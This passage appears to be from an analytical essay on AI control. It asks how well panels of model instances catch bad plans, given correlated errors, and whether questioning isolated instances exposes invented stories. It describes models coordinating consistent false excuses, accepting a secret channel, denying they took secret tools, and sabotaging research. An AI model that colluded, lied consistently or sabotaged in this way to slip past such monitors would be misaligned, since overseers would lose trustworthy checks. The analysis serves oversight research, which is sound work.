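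The formula describes how reliable an average of votes is, not how often at least one judge objects. Regrouping Kohli's counts shows what would happen if a developer treated any disagreement as a warning. The table covers 1,000 sentence pairs.

| | Majority verdict right | Majority verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agreed | 290 | 29 |
| At least one disagreed | 430 | 251 |

Disagreement would have flagged 90% of the panel's mistakes (251 of 280), but also 60% of its correct verdicts. The judges were wrong on 9% of the pairs where they were unanimous, while judges whose errors were independent would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Many of the pairs were deliberately ambiguous, so disagreement and error rates are probably higher than on clear cases. Plans can be ambiguous too, and disagreement may then reflect a vague rule rather than a bad plan.

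Errors can be highly correlated without every judge sharing them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the majority was wrong, there was usually a dissenter with the right answer. Without an answer key, though, a developer couldn't have told which dissenters were right.

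Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of judges. If two judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The same formula applies to bad plans. In the example at the start of this section, each judge misses 70% of them, so two judges both miss 49% + 21% × ρ. With Liu's correlation of 0.68 for samples of one model, both miss 63%. With the correlation for models from different families, both miss 59%, so replacing one judge with a model from another family would catch only four more bad plans in every hundred. If each judge missed 50% and the correlation stayed at 0.68, both would miss 42%.

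Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from mixing families among 15 open models. Most of their comparisons used simple classifiers that read a model's internal state rather than its stated verdict. With one type of classifier, using two families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

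The models also shared errors in their stated verdicts. On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false. On a fourth set, made up of simple statements such as comparisons between numbers, less than 3% was false. Agreement between two models is therefore much stronger evidence for some kinds of question than for others.

Some shared errors can be detected even when the judges agree. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. This proved that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims on the three harder sets were false. But the check can't detect a model's error if it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. A developer could similarly ask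 some instances whether a plan should go ahead and others whether someone should stop it. If most of each group say yes, the approvals are weak evidence that the plan is good.

Models can share an apparent error without sharing a blind spot. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. The possible causes it lists include shared training, disagreement among the human raters, and conventions that nobody had written down for the judges. In the last two cases, the judges may have agreed for good reason, and the answer key may have been wrong.

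### Open questions leave more room to differ

Liu's results are more encouraging than the others. Four different models, each answering once, got 70% of the questions in a 30-question mathematics competition right, while a majority vote over 32 samples from one model got 43%. Extra samples from one model stopped helping after about eight. When all four models agreed on an answer in a larger set of mathematics problems, they were right 99.5% of the time.

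The difference probably comes from the kind of answer. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that make different mistakes rarely agree. On multiple-choice science questions, which offer only a few wrong answers, Liu's unanimous panels were right only 77% of the time. A yes-or-no verdict on a plan has only one possible wrong answer, so models that get it wrong will agree even if they made different mistakes.

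Tan, Sun and colleagues also used open questions, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B consistently made. This is a strict test because Llama had to repeat the same error in every sample, and Llama is also the larger model. Still, the result suggests that a developer would learn more by asking what a plan would do, or what could go wrong with it, than by asking only whether to approve it.

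A developer could have several models write the same program separately and compare the results. Liu tried this by running independently written programs on the same inputs and counting two as agreeing if their outputs were identical. When a group was unanimous, 95% of its programs passed separate tests, compared with 53% when the group was split. Comparing results would help more against faulty programs than against forbidden shortcuts, because all the models might take the same shortcut.

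Giving instances different descriptions of the plan might also break a false consensus. Kohli found that rewording the prompt, reordering the labels or raising the temperature barely changed the correlation between judges, and that asking for reasoning increased it. But Kohli applied each change to all nine judges at once, so the results don't show what happens when judges read different descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted Zeng and Rudzicz's secret channel under a neutral description and always refused it when the offer called it unfair. If five instances had all read the neutral description, they would have approved unanimously, but one that read the blunter version would almost certainly have objected. The blunter description must be accurate, though, because an instance might also object to a harmless plan if someone called it unfair.

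### Comparing separate stories

Some alignment researchers have proposed questioning isolated instances of a model about the same matter and looking for contradictions. An instance that has sabotaged a research project has to invent a reason for the failure, and another instance might invent a different one.

A 2025 experiment tested whether instances could give consistent excuses. The experimenter asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, both now old, to play a student who needed an excuse for skipping homework to play video games. In one condition, the experimenter also told the model that other instances would receive the same request and instructed it to give the excuse it expected to be most common. Of o3's 100 excuses in this condition, 91 involved illness, and 90 of those were compatible with each other. At that rate, two instances would both blame illness 83% of the time, and five would all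 do so 62% of the time. Without the instruction, no kind of excuse made up more than 75% of the answers. The results for GPT-4o were less clear.

The prompt told the models to lie and to coordinate, so the experiment measured whether they could do so, not whether they would on their own. It also covered only the opening line of a story. In a reply, one reader suggested varying the follow-up questions. For example, the questioner might tell one instance that an extension is fine and ask why it hadn't requested one sooner, which makes the most obvious answer harder to predict. In a more realistic case, researchers could give instances slightly different assignments and check whether their results contradict each other.

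Asking more questions gives invented stories more chances to diverge. If two instances gave compatible answers to each new question 83% of the time, independently, they would avoid contradiction across ten questions only about 15% of the time. But honest instances can also contradict each other, especially when they are guessing why something failed. If they did so on 2% of questions, ten questions would produce a false alarm 18% of the time. Contradictions are stronger evidence of an invented story when the questions concern facts that both instances have in their contexts, such as which files they changed. The reader also expected the method to work only for a while, because people would eventually lose such a complex game to a much more capable AI.

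Instances can give the same flat denial without coordinating. For example, comparing the reports of the Claude Sonnet 5 instances that denied accepting Zeng and Rudzicz's secret tools would have revealed no contradiction.
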